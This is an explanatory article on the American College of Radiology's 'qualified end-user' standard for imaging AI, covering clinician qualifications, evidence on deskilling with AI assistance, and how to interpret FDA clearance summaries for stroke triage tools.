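# Qualified end-users of imaging AI: what a clinician must know to judge a model's output

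## What a qualified end-user is and where the standard comes from

In medical imaging, a qualified end-user is a clinician who can interpret an image without an artificial intelligence (AI) model, has training in the specific model being used, and can tell whether its output is valid. The term comes from the American College of Radiology (ACR), a US professional society of radiologists, radiation oncologists and medical physicists. The ACR used the term in draft legislation in October 2024 and in a practice parameter, its name for a document of recommended conduct, in May 2026.

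An imaging AI model is software trained on examples to perform a task on new images, such as detecting bleeding in the brain on a computed tomography (CT) scan, measuring an organ, estimating bone density or drafting the wording of a report. Radiologists now use such software routinely. Tessa Cook, who chairs the College's Commission on Informatics and led the committee that wrote the parameter, reported in a 2026 column that nearly 90% of surveyed members use some form of AI in practice. Radiology accounts for roughly 80% of the medical AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale. A clinician signs the report whatever the model's output, so patients depend on that clinician to notice when the model is wrong.

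### One examination, from scanner to signed report

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with a sudden severe headache, and a technologist performs a CT scan of the head. The hospital uses a model that flags bleeding inside the skull, so it is the model's deployer. The technologist affects the result before the model runs, because a blurred scan or the wrong scanning protocol gives the software poor images to analyse. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written by the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, therefore recommends that technologists in such a workflow learn what images the model requires and how to recognise and fix bad ones.

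The scan then goes to the hospital's image archive, known as PACS (picture archiving and communication system), and routing rules send a copy to the model. A rule might include head scans of adults and exclude those of children. The model processes the images, a step called inference, and returns an output for that examination. Sometimes it returns nothing usable because the image quality is inadequate or the file format is unsupported. The College encourages manufacturers to display whether the model is still processing, has finished or has rejected the scan, and why. The absence of a flag could mean that the model found no bleeding or that it never analysed the scan, and a radiologist who cannot tell which may be falsely reassured.

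A model's output depends on its type. Computer-aided triage (CADt) moves an urgent case up the worklist, the queue of examinations awaiting a radiologist. Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks a suspicious spot, and computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding, for instance by scoring how likely a lump is to be cancer. Other models return a measurement, and the newest return text, up to a complete draft report.

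Suppose the hospital's model is a triage tool and it flags the scan, which moves the case up the queue. A radiologist examines the images, compares them with the flag, and decides whether the patient is bleeding. If the radiologist sees no blood, they should override the output, meaning reject or change it. The radiologist then dictates and signs a report, and the emergency physicians treat the patient based on that report.

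Radiologists apply their judgement when they open a scan, which is rather late with triage software. If the model misses a haemorrhage, flagged cases move ahead of that scan, and no radiologist can correct the error until they reach it. Hospitals also differ in which outputs they release before anyone has reviewed them. The American College of Radiology leaves each practice to consider whether outputs go straight into the patient's record or only after a qualified end-user's review, and whether other staff or patients can see them directly. But it recommends against communicating or permanently storing an output unless a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the ordinary report.

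Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a model performs on its own. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding and the model flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 855 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity is 95%. The model has then missed 10 haemorrhages and raised 45 false alarms, and the radiologist cannot tell from either figure which 55 scans it got wrong.

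Neither figure measures what happens when a person and a model work together. Researchers measure this with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases under different conditions, such as with and without the model's output. The researchers then compare every reading with a reference diagnosis. A model with excellent sensitivity in its own tests can still help clinicians little, or mislead them on the cases it gets wrong.

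### The three demands in the definition

The American College of Radiology's parameter defines a qualified end-user as a licensed practitioner (the 2024 draft used "physician") who is qualified and trained to "independently interpret medical images" without the model's help. The practitioner must also have specific qualifications and training in using the model, "including the ability to assess the validity of its output". This wording comes from a text in the College's document system that has no line recording its adoption, so the version the College's Council passed may differ in detail.

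The first requirement, on which the others depend, is that the user can interpret images independently. A clinician who could not find a small haemorrhage unaided cannot tell when the model has missed one. For this, the American College of Radiology requires users to show the qualifications set out in its existing parameter or standard for the type of imaging in question, so a clinician who uses a model on CT scans needs the College's qualifications for CT. An alternative version in the College's *Model Legislative Language* (2024) covers AI devices across medicine and requires the user to be able to carry out the same diagnostic, prognostic or therapeutic procedure without the device.

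The definition refers to training in the imaging AI model in use, which is narrower than a general education in AI. Read literally, it means that a radiologist who has learned the haemorrhage tool is not yet a qualified end-user of a tool for detecting clots in the lungs. The College recommends documented training procedures that match the complexity of the clinical task, and it includes training logs among the records a practice should keep for each model.

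A hospital can look up a licence and file a training log, but it can judge the ability to assess validity only from performance. Neither document contains a test for that ability, a pass mark, or a definition of "valid". The wording makes the ability part of the training, as though a course on the model would provide it. Yet this is the requirement that protects the patient. Elsewhere in the parameter, the College states it separately, recommending that only people "who can accurately assess the veracity of the model output" use the technology.

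Cook explains that users must keep assessing a model even after it has performed well, because AI is probabilistic. Its behaviour can vary, sometimes subtly and unpredictably, whereas a button in an electronic record does the same thing each time. Many imaging models, however, return the same answer whenever they process the same file. Users cannot foresee the answer for the next scan, particularly if it differs from the examples on which the developers trained the model.

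### What users should understand about a model

The American College of Radiology goes on to list what users should clearly understand about a model before they rely on it:

- how it works, including the type of input it requires and the data it uses for inference;
- its regulatory clearance and its intended use, which is the purpose, patients, images and users for which the regulator has allowed its sale;
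- the nature of its output and how to interpret it (a coloured patch on a scan might outline a haemorrhage, or might only show which region weighed most in a score);
- its capabilities and limitations;
- how image acquisition may alter its performance, through image quality, scanning protocol or the make of the machine;
- how patient characteristics such as age, gender, race and ethnicity may do the same, and what that means for clinical decisions;
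- how its performance depends on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the disease.

Much of this is in the instructions for use (IFU), the document in which a manufacturer must describe how to use an FDA-cleared model and how it performed in the tests that led to clearance. The College wants users to have easy access to the IFU from the day a model enters use. But the later items on the list concern the hospital as much as the product. No manufacturer's document can cover how one hospital's ageing scanner handles restless patients, or how many of the people scanned there have a bleed. Practices are supposed to fill part of that gap through local acceptance testing, which means trying a model on their own cases against criteria agreed beforehand, and to share the results when they train users. The American College of Radiology has also added a calculator to its online catalogue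 of cleared products, which practices can use to predict a commercial model's errors from the disease rates among their own patients.

The item about how the model works is the hardest to take literally, because developers often cannot trace why a model scored one scan high and another low. In June 2025 the College supported a resolution before the American Medical Association that called for transparency in how medical AI reaches its decisions. The association's delegates did not adopt it, reasoning that existing policies already covered AI, according to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025). In the parameter, the College only encourages manufacturers to disclose details such as which images a model used for inference and, where regulation allows, how confident its output is. So a working radiologist can realistically have only a practical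 understanding of the model, which covers what goes in, what comes out, and when the output deserves less trust.

Even that is a lot to know. A radiologist whose hospital runs a dozen models needs to know it for each one, and to learn it again when a manufacturer releases a new version that behaves differently. The College sets no minimum and does not rank the items, so the practice has to decide whether a user who understands the intended use well but has only a vague idea of prevalence qualifies.

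### From draft law to practice parameter

The definition began as a proposal for lawmakers from the American College of Radiology, in a working draft of model text dated 18 October 2024. Under it, only qualified end-users could use an imaging AI device, and one of them would have to review and validate all relevant output before anyone made a decision about the patient's care. That user would keep the authority to amend or overrule the output without pressure from the deployer or anyone else. Deployers would have to set up a governance group that includes qualified end-users, keep an inventory of devices, monitor them continuously, and record at least the number or percentage of cases in which users overrode or disagreed with the device. The draft also calls for penalties for noncompliance.

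This model legislation binds no one until a legislature enacts it. Professional bodies offer such text to lawmakers, who may copy, change or ignore it. The American College of Radiology offers to help state radiology societies that are considering bills on AI in healthcare.

The practice parameter went through the College's own approval process. On 15 August 2025, the American College of Radiology (2025) opened a draft to its members for comment until 26 September. The College's *2026 PPTS Virtual Meeting Resolutions* (2026) lists the draft on the agenda of a virtual meeting in April 2026. The Council approved the parameter at the College's annual meeting in Washington, DC. In a post of 13 May, SIIM (2026) said the vote took place the previous week. Parameters that pass at the annual meeting take effect on 1 October of the same year.

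The American College of Radiology's parameter keeps the 2024 draft law's definition almost unchanged but makes most of the surrounding language less strict. Where the draft law says deployers "must" act, the parameter mostly says practices "should" or "may". The draft law required review of every relevant output before care decisions. The parameter asks each practice to consider such review and recommends against passing on unreviewed outputs. It also makes counting overrides optional, as one way to identify users who need more training or models that perform badly. The draft law applies only to software that counts as a medical device under federal law, whereas the parameter also covers AI outside current FDA device regulation, including generative tools. The parameter excludes scheduling and billing tools, as well as AI that operates only within the scanner, such as software that speeds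 up magnetic resonance imaging.

The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards Development and Revision Handbook* describes practice parameters as recommended conduct that individual circumstances and available resources may modify. The College bases them on current literature, expert opinion, open comment and informal consensus. The preamble to the approved AI parameter describes it as an educational tool, states that it is not intended to set a legal standard of care, and cautions against using it in litigation over a clinician's decisions. A practitioner may responsibly depart from the parameter, and one who does so substantially "may consider" noting the reasons in the patient's record.

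Courts do not have to accept a professional body's disclaimer, and the footnote from the American College of Radiology (ACR) cites a case on each side. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to treat an ACR standard on fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging, as a national rule on who may perform it, relying on the document's stated educational purpose. Ten years earlier, a concurring opinion in an Arizona appeal said that specialty organisations' published standards are useful in determining a practitioner's duty, although they do not themselves fix it. When the ACR invited comments on its draft in 2025, it promoted the document as "a nationally recognized standard", which is somewhat at odds with the preamble.

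For most radiologists, the pressure to comply will probably come from within the profession. According to the American College of Radiology, practices that implement AI responsibly can earn a designation from its quality-assurance programme, which covers many of the same topics as the parameter, and the Council has also approved work towards formal accreditation.

The definition rests on a considered professional consensus about who ought to be able to catch a model's errors. Whether meeting the definition enables someone to catch those errors is an empirical question. There is reason to expect that it does, since a reader who can find a haemorrhage unaided has independent evidence to check the model's flag against. But people show automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, so a radiologist who reads well alone may read differently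 with the model's mark already on the screen. A licence and a training log do not record how often their holder rejects wrong outputs. Researchers can measure that by planting wrong outputs in a reader study and counting how many the readers accept.

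## Reading the images without the model

A qualified end-user must first be able to interpret images without the model. Hospitals seldom test this when they install a model. They rely on qualifications the clinician already holds under the American College of Radiology's standards for each type of imaging, which are based mostly on certificates, courses and the number of cases read. Those standards were a reasonable guide to unaided skill when radiologists read nearly all images without a model, but they are a weaker guide for a radiologist who has had a model's marks on the screen for several years.

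### Qualifying to read CT

The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR Practice Parameter for Performing and Interpreting Diagnostic Computed Tomography (CT)*, last amended in 2023, sets out the qualifications for reading CT. Most readers qualify through board certification in radiology or by completing an accredited residency, the years of supervised specialist training after medical school. Physicians from other specialties may read CT of one part of the body if they have completed a residency in their own field and taken accredited courses in reading that kind of scan. All readers must also know the physics, radiation hazards and common image artefacts of CT.

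The parameter doesn't specify a number of cases. It calls for "engagement" in supervising, interpreting and reporting CT, and the College presumes that a completed radiology residency provides enough experience. On a strict reading, a radiologist can therefore become a qualified end-user of a CT model without showing how many scans they have read.

The numbers come from *Interpreting Physician*, the American College of Radiology's criteria for its separate programme for accrediting CT facilities. A radiologist who finished residency but lacks board certification must have interpreted 500 CT examinations in the past 36 months, unless they finished residency in the past 24 months. A physician from another specialty needs 500 supervised cases in the past 36 months and 200 hours of accredited education. To continue qualifying, a reader can either keep up their board's continuing certification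 or show 200 CT examinations in 36 months. Someone who reads one organ system across several types of scanner needs 200 cross-sectional studies in that period, but only 60 must be CT examinations of that system, an average of fewer than two a month.

The continuing requirement used to be higher. Health Imaging's *ACR eases continuing experience accreditation* describes the earlier rule as an average of nine examinations a month, or 324 over 36 months, and attributes the change to several members' concerns. The American College of Radiology also lets readers count double-reads and cases they reviewed for a peer-review programme. The criteria exempt occasional readers if their combined reads stay within 5% of the practice's volume and the institution has a written process for reviewing them.

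### The mammography rules

US law is much more specific about mammograms. The FDA's regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, published online in the eCFR as *Quality standards*, set out the requirements physicians must meet to read mammograms.

| Stage | Requirement for the interpreting physician |
|---|---|
| Before reading independently | A state medical licence; board certification, or at least 3 months of formal training in mammography; 60 hours of documented education, 15 of them from the past 3 years; 240 examinations read under direct supervision within the past 6 months |
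| Continuing experience | 960 examinations in 24 months |
| Continuing education | 15 credits in 36 months, with at least 6 in each mammographic modality the physician uses |
| Before reading a new modality | 8 hours of training in it |
| After falling below the volume requirement | 240 supervised examinations, or enough to bring the 24-month total back to 960, whichever is fewer |

Physicians may do the 240 supervised readings during the last two years of a radiology residency if they then become board certified at the first opportunity. The regulation also counts multi-reading, in which more than one physician interprets the same examination. The supervised readings come closest to a test of skill, because a qualified colleague sees what the newcomer finds and misses, but the regulation sets no minimum score.

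The continuing legal requirement for American readers works out at 40 examinations a month, or 480 a year. Readers in some screening programmes read many more. The British readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* read between 2,300 and 15,000 examinations a year, with a mean of 6,000.

Volume rules establish that a physician has read many images recently. They don't cover how hard the cases were or whether the physician ever learned which readings were wrong. The FDA acknowledged this gap when it proposed the rules in the Federal Register (1996). It noted that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for interpreting mammograms, and offered training and experience requirements as a minimum.

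The regulation partly fills the gap with a yearly audit. Each facility must follow up its positive mammograms and compare pathology results with what the physician reported. It then calculates three figures for each physician:

- positive predictive value, here the share of patients with positive mammograms who receive a cancer diagnosis within a year;
- the cancer detection rate per 1,000 women screened;
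- the recall rate, which is the share of screening mammograms that led to a request for more images.

A designated physician reviews the figures and tells each colleague their own results. There is no pass mark here either, and it would be hard to set a fair one for physicians who read few mammograms. If five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, a physician who reads 960 screening mammograms in two years will see about five cancers. Missing one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by a fifth, so chance alone could make a good reader look poor.

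Even so, mammography is a better basis than CT for judging AI users, because someone compares each reader's findings with the patients' outcomes. The eight-hour rule also sets a precedent for retraining people when the technology changes, but it applies to new ways of making the image, so adding an AI model to an existing mammography system does not trigger it.

The personnel rules do not distinguish aided from unaided reading. A mammographer can satisfy the regulation by reading all 960 examinations with a model's marks on display, and the 200 CT scans in the College's accreditation criteria can be read the same way. A case log may therefore no longer show practice at independent interpretation. How much that matters depends on whether the skill lasts without practice.

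### Whether the skill survives routine use

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for growths on live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detection model in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the model on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the model arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

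The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the model was introduced, the rate in unaided procedures was 28.4% (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unaided procedures was 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

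The study's obvious weakness is that it followed no centre without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total volume in the study rose from 795 procedures to 1,382. The doctors were busier and were examining a different mix of patients. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the inspection happens, and in more than a third of cases they did not know the reason for the examination.

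Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group contained more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise the detection rate. They also mention regression to the mean as a possible explanation for the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates. A centre whose rate is unusually high by chance in one quarter tends to have a lower rate in the next. But regression to the mean should also raise the rate at centres that had a poor quarter by chance, and unaided detection fell at all four centres.

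In the later period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the model on and 22.4% with it off. Before the model was introduced, they had found them in 28.4%. The researchers interpreted this as a decline in the doctors' own detection, which the model partly offset. But the same numbers would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the model helped a little, and the study cannot show which explanation is right. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

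Other evidence on colonoscopy points the other way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about working with detection software. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, had three senior radiologists reread 980 chest CT scans. The radiologists had first reported these scans before their hospital adopted a model for finding lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. After using the model for about 26 months, they stopped, reread the scans without it, and read them once more after three months without AI.

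In the original reports, they had recorded a nodule in 37.8% of the scans. On the first rereading, they recorded one in 26.5%, which was 110 fewer scans. After three months without the model, the figure rose to 43.2%. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less.

Each radiologist read the same scans every time, so a change in patients cannot explain these results, though it might explain those from Poland. But the first readings were real clinical reports and the later ones were a research exercise from the images alone, so the initial drop may partly reflect the different task. The last two readings are easier to compare, but by the third the radiologists had already seen the scans twice and may have remembered some of them. Wu and colleagues also had no independent check on which nodules were real, so a higher figure could mean better detection or more false alarms, and the study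 cannot be used to calculate any radiologist's sensitivity.

If the effect is real, the rebound probably means that the radiologists searched less thoroughly while they had the model and started searching thoroughly again when it was gone. If they had forgotten what a small nodule looks like, they would probably not have recovered in three months just by returning to ordinary work. Searching less thoroughly is less alarming than forgetting, but it is still a problem for a hospital when its software fails. It is also a problem in everyday use, because a radiologist who could find a nodule unaided but has stopped looking for it will not notice when the model misses one.

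van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the Polish study's own title, object to treating every such change as damage. They call it skill reallocation: clinicians practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and can put their attention elsewhere, for example into exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only where institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is absent or misleading. That is fair as far as it goes. But a qualified end-user has to catch the model's errors, so the ability to search unaided is one that this particular job cannot give away.

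### Trainees who learn with a model

An experienced radiologist may lose the skill of reading images without a model, but a trainee may never acquire it. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls the trainee's risk "never-skilling". If a model does the difficult part of each interpretation from the start of training, the trainee gets fewer chances to struggle with a case, commit to an answer and find out why it was wrong.

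This could happen in British radiology training without anyone deciding on it. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI training and assessment*, point out that trainees learn pattern recognition on large numbers of routine X-rays. If software sends the abnormal films straight to senior staff, and perhaps one day reports those it classes as normal with high confidence, too few may be left for trainees to learn from. Similarly, a resident whose hospital runs stroke and haemorrhage detection software may rarely have seen those conditions without a flag, even though some training schemes make residents pass a test on urgent conditions before they may issue provisional reports out of hours.

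Never-skilling is a plausible worry, but so far there is little direct evidence for it. Most experiments measure how trainees perform while the model is helping them. In work by Rudie and colleagues, summarised in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, trainees reached the correct diagnosis on brain MRI 55% of the time with AI and 30% without it. That is a large benefit for the patients, but it does not show that the trainees learned anything. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score 150 chest X-rays for the severity of COVID-19 with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the workflow. This study also compared performance under different working conditions. To detect never-skilling, researchers would have to take the model away after months or years and compare the trainees with others who had learned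 without one.

A few studies have tested the use of AI as a teacher, and the results are mildly encouraging:

- Twelve residents learned to grade breast ultrasound findings in a randomised study that the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes. Those who studied alone scored 38 on average, those with computer-aided diagnosis 52, and those with an expert teacher 54.
- Medical students who trained with AI on 100 cases became better at identifying hip fractures, while another group who trained on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*.
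- Dental students in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, a randomised study of finding decay between teeth, were no more accurate after training with AI than after ordinary teaching. They could still read the X-rays independently once the software was gone.

The dental result is the most relevant because it concerns how students read images unaided afterwards. But the exposure was short, and the students had already completed conventional radiology training. A British radiology residency usually lasts five years, and a resident who starts today may spend all of it working with a model. Teaching software that corrects students after they attempt a case also differs considerably from software that gives an answer first to a tired resident with a full worklist.

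A trainee can also acquire the wrong habits, which are harder to spot than a missing skill because the trainee may seem competent. Kay Wu describes a resident who looks at a spot the model has highlighted and interprets it in a way that supports the model's conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility that residents who see only the films a model leaves for them will form a distorted idea of what is normal.

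In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which AI assistance reduced how far endoscopists' eyes travelled over the bowel wall and led them to mistake more normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that users wait for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. The experiment measured behaviour with the model running, so whether the habit persists without it is an open question.

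Such habits would especially weaken a reader's ability to check the model. Suppose a model often misses nodules near the diaphragm, and a resident has learned to search where the model's marks usually appear. The resident will find most of what the model finds and tend to miss the same nodules, so an audit comparing the two would show excellent agreement.

### Ways to keep the skill

The most common proposal is to switch the model off from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice without AI, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of clinicians' performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic sessions without AI for trainees, along with structured assessments of competence.

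The Polish study casts doubt on the idea that regular practice without the model preserves skill. After the model was introduced, the endoscopists still performed 648 of their 1,382 procedures without it, which is nearly half and far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice. Either AI exposure caused their unaided detection to fall despite this regular unaided work, or unaided work does protect the skill and something else probably caused the fall. The chest CT study is more encouraging, since detection rose after three months without AI, but those radiologists stopped using the model completely and there was no comparison group that kept using it. Neither study tested a schedule of practice sessions, and how many a radiologist would need is unknown.

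Agarwal and colleagues consider setting aside some X-rays for trainees to read without AI. They acknowledge that this is ethically difficult, because those patients would go without whatever protection the model offers. They also suggest showing the model's output only to staff who already report independently, so that residents have to reach their own conclusions while a senior colleague still sees the output. They think it reasonable to keep AI out of the on-call test, which residents take early in their training. The article reports no trial of these proposals.

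Kay Wu suggests having the trainee interpret the image first, then revealing the model's assessment. Unlike switching the model off, this lets every patient benefit from the software. If the system saves the first answer, the department also builds up a record of unaided performance from ordinary work. Mammography facilities could add that record to the outcomes audit they already run for each physician. The record would also suit CT, where the American College of Radiology already accepts monitoring of a reader's accuracy as an alternative to continuing experience.

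The method adds time to every case, and a hurried reader can defeat it by entering a first answer without much thought. It also fits poorly with triage software, because radiologists who see that a scan has moved to the top of the worklist already know what the model found. No one has shown that the method preserves skill over the years. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers noted that techniques for making people think before they accept an automated answer look promising in behavioural research, but that few studies have tested their effect on outcomes that matter to patients.

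## Checking what the model is cleared to do

A radiologist who can read a head scan unaided still needs to know which findings a model covers, in which patients, and what its output allows a clinician to conclude. In the United States, most of this information is in the 510(k) summary, a public account of what the FDA cleared, and the manufacturer's instructions for use (IFU), which cover the same topics in more detail.

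### How a model gets its clearance

US law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet general rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements written for a specific type of device. Class III devices need full premarket approval. Most image-processing software is in class II.

To sell a class II device, a manufacturer normally sends the FDA a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The manufacturer can't market the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a legally marketed device that does not itself need premarket approval (Federal Register, 2025). A manufacturer with no suitable predicate can instead use the De Novo route, in which the FDA writes special controls that later products of the same type must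 meet. Two of the categories in this section, CADx and CADt, began that way. The FDA classified the first CADx product, QuantX, in 2017 and the first CADt product, ContaCT, in 2018 (RAPS, *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices*).

Clearance means that a regulator judged the tool similar to an existing product. It does not certify any particular level of accuracy, so two cleared tools for the same disease can miss very different numbers of patients.

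Each clearance has a number beginning with K, which leads to a record in the FDA's public database. The record for NeuroICH, a brain-haemorrhage tool, for example, gives the regulation number, a three-letter product code, the decision date and a link to the summary. It also shows that the agency did not authorise a plan for future changes (FDA, 2024). In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2026) called 510(k) summaries the public's primary source on a device's background, performance and limitations. The College bases its online catalogue on them.

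### What each type of output permits

The product code is the quickest way to find out what kind of tool a hospital has bought. Four device types cover most software used to look for disease. The eCFR describes what each type does and what its manufacturer must show.

| Type, regulation and product codes | What the model returns | What a clinician may conclude | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
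| CADe, 892.2070 (MYN) | Marks on parts of an image that may be abnormal | The marked area deserves a look, and the rest of the image still needs a full reading | Readers perform better with the model |
| CADx, 892.2060 (POK) | Information about how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | There is one more piece of evidence about that lesion | Readers perform better with the model |
| Combined detection and diagnosis, 892.2090 (QBS, QDQ) | The location and character of a fracture, lesion or other specific finding | There is evidence to weigh with the whole image and the patient's history | Readers who resemble the intended users detect or diagnose better with the model |
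| CADt, 892.2080 (QAS, QFM) | A notification that an examination may contain an urgent finding, with no location | Someone should read this examination sooner | Triage works, for example by shortening the time to review |

A manufacturer of triage software does not have to show that anyone diagnoses more accurately with the software's flag, so a clinician who treats the flag as a diagnosis is relying on a benefit that was not tested for clearance. The rule for computer-aided detection (CADe) software excludes triage and recommending a diagnosis, so a CADe mark on a chest X-ray is not a reason to reorder the worklist.

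For the three types that assist interpretation, the labelling must also describe the intended reading protocol, such as whether the radiologist should read the image before looking at the marks or have them on the screen from the start. The manufacturer's evidence of better reading comes from people who followed these instructions, so it may not cover a radiologist who reverses the order.

Measurement tools come under other regulations, while risk scores and draft reports raise difficulties of their own.

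### Reading one summary line by line

Harrison-AI Medical, an Australian company, makes Annalise Enterprise, a triage tool for stroke. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 3 March 2026 under number K253818. Most of what a user needs from the 21-page summary is in the indications for use and the performance data.

The tool is cleared to detect acute infarct, meaning brain tissue that has recently died because its blood supply failed. The dead area must be at least 5 millilitres and lie in the cerebral hemispheres or the cerebellum. The tool also covers an abnormally dense artery at the front of the brain's circulation. It does not cover lacunar infarcts (small ones deep in the brain), brainstem infarcts or infarcts caused by blocked veins. Staff told only that their hospital has "stroke AI" would not know most of these details.

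The definition includes blockages of the basilar artery, which supplies much of the brainstem, but excludes brainstem infarcts, so a user would need to ask the manufacturer how the tool handles a basilar stroke. According to the summary, specificity may also fall when an infarct is smaller than 5 millilitres, presumably because the model flags some of these infarcts and those flags counted as false alarms in the test.

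The model is cleared for CT of the brain without injected contrast. A contrast scan or an MRI is outside the clearance.

The summary is less helpful on scanners. The test images came from GE Healthcare, NeuroLogica, Siemens and Toshiba machines, with slices up to 5 millimetres thick. The indications don't rule out Philips scanners, but a hospital that owns only Philips machines will find no evidence from them in the summary.

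The clearance covers only patients aged 22 or older. Many hospitals treat 18-year-olds as adults, so a routing rule that sends every adult head scan to the model will wrongly include patients aged 18 to 21.

The intended users are trained clinicians whose qualifications and scope of practice cover reading brain CT. This is close to the College's requirement that a qualified end-user be able to read the scan unaided.

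The test cases came from five US hospital networks, and none had been used to train the model. There were 977 cases with slices of 1.5 millimetres or less and 1,050 with thicker slices. At least two neuroradiologists judged each case that had advanced imaging, and a third settled disagreements. The patients' average age was 67, just over half were women, and about 80% were white. The summary puts patients of all other known races into one group, which makes up 12% of the total, or roughly 118 people in the thin-slice set. It therefore cannot show whether the tool works equally well for, say, Black and Asian patients.

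The results take more care, because the summary reports ten pairs of them. The model gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. A low threshold catches more infarcts and raises more false alarms. These are the two ends of the range for each slice thickness:

| Slice thickness | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm or less | Lowest | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 mm or less | Highest | 84.5% | 93.1% |
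| Over 1.5 mm, up to 5 mm | Lowest | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Over 1.5 mm, up to 5 mm | Highest | 78.1% | 91.9% |

Depending on the threshold, the tool would miss between about 11 and 22 of every 100 patients with a qualifying infarct. A radiologist who has read the summary can't tell where in that range the tool falls without knowing which threshold the hospital uses. Specificity also varies with slice thickness, even at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.1009, it was 93.1% on thin slices and 87.0% on thicker ones, so the false-positive rate nearly doubled, from 6.9% to 13.0%. The two sets of cases were not identical, so thickness may not explain the whole gap.

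The summary gives an average time to notification of 81.6 seconds, from a bench test on 277 positive cases. It compares this with 58.7 minutes, a published figure for how long stroke scans waited before someone opened them, and suggests a saving of up to about an hour. But the patient benefits only when a clinician responds to the alert and opens the scan, which the bench test did not measure.

The choice of predicate shows how loose the comparison can be. Harrison-AI compared its tool with Rapid NCCT Stroke, which looks for bleeding and blocked large arteries. The two products do not look for the same thing, but the FDA accepted that the differences raised no new kinds of safety question and that the manufacturer's own testing addressed them. The summary gives a "typical, but not prescriptive" bar of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for triage devices, while the predicate's sensitivity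 for blocked arteries was 63.5%.

The instructions for use give details that a daily user needs but a summary leaves out. For triage software, the eCFR requires labelling that describes user training, compatible scanners and protocols, the input images the model needs, situations where it may fail, and its results in relevant subgroups. Annalise Enterprise's interface links to an electronic copy of its instructions, so a radiologist can check an exclusion with the scan still open.

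### Why an unflagged scan is not a negative result

The Annalise summary warns that the tool is not a "rule-out device", meaning that a patient may have an infarct even if the tool sends no notification. Almost every triage tool for stroke carries a similar warning, and the figures for another product show why.

The FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke in August 2025. It flags bleeding in the brain and large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries that surgeons can sometimes remove in time. Its sensitivity was 96.4% for bleeding and 69.6% for large vessel occlusion, which it missed in 34 of 112 patients. It also flagged 12 of the 115 patients who had neither condition, so a flag does not confirm the diagnosis.

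Many radiologists would miss those 34 even if they read the scan carefully. In a separate reader study, radiologists found only 47.9% of large vessel occlusions on the same type of scan, which is worse than the software. CT without contrast is a poor test for a blocked artery, whether a radiologist or software reads it. The Brainomix summary accordingly states that all cases should have angiography, a scan that uses contrast to show the vessels. So when the software doesn't flag a scan from a patient with stroke symptoms, the user may need to order a different examination as well as read the first one properly.

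A missed finding is only one reason a tool may not flag a scan. The finding may be outside the tool's scope. Brainomix's tool covers two segments of artery, and the company does not claim that it detects matching blockages on both sides of the brain. The hospital may also have bought a configuration that does less than the product's name suggests. Brainomix sells three, one of which reports only bleeding, and a neurologist who assumes that it also checks for blocked arteries will misinterpret every unflagged scan. As with any model, the scan may also never have gone through the software.

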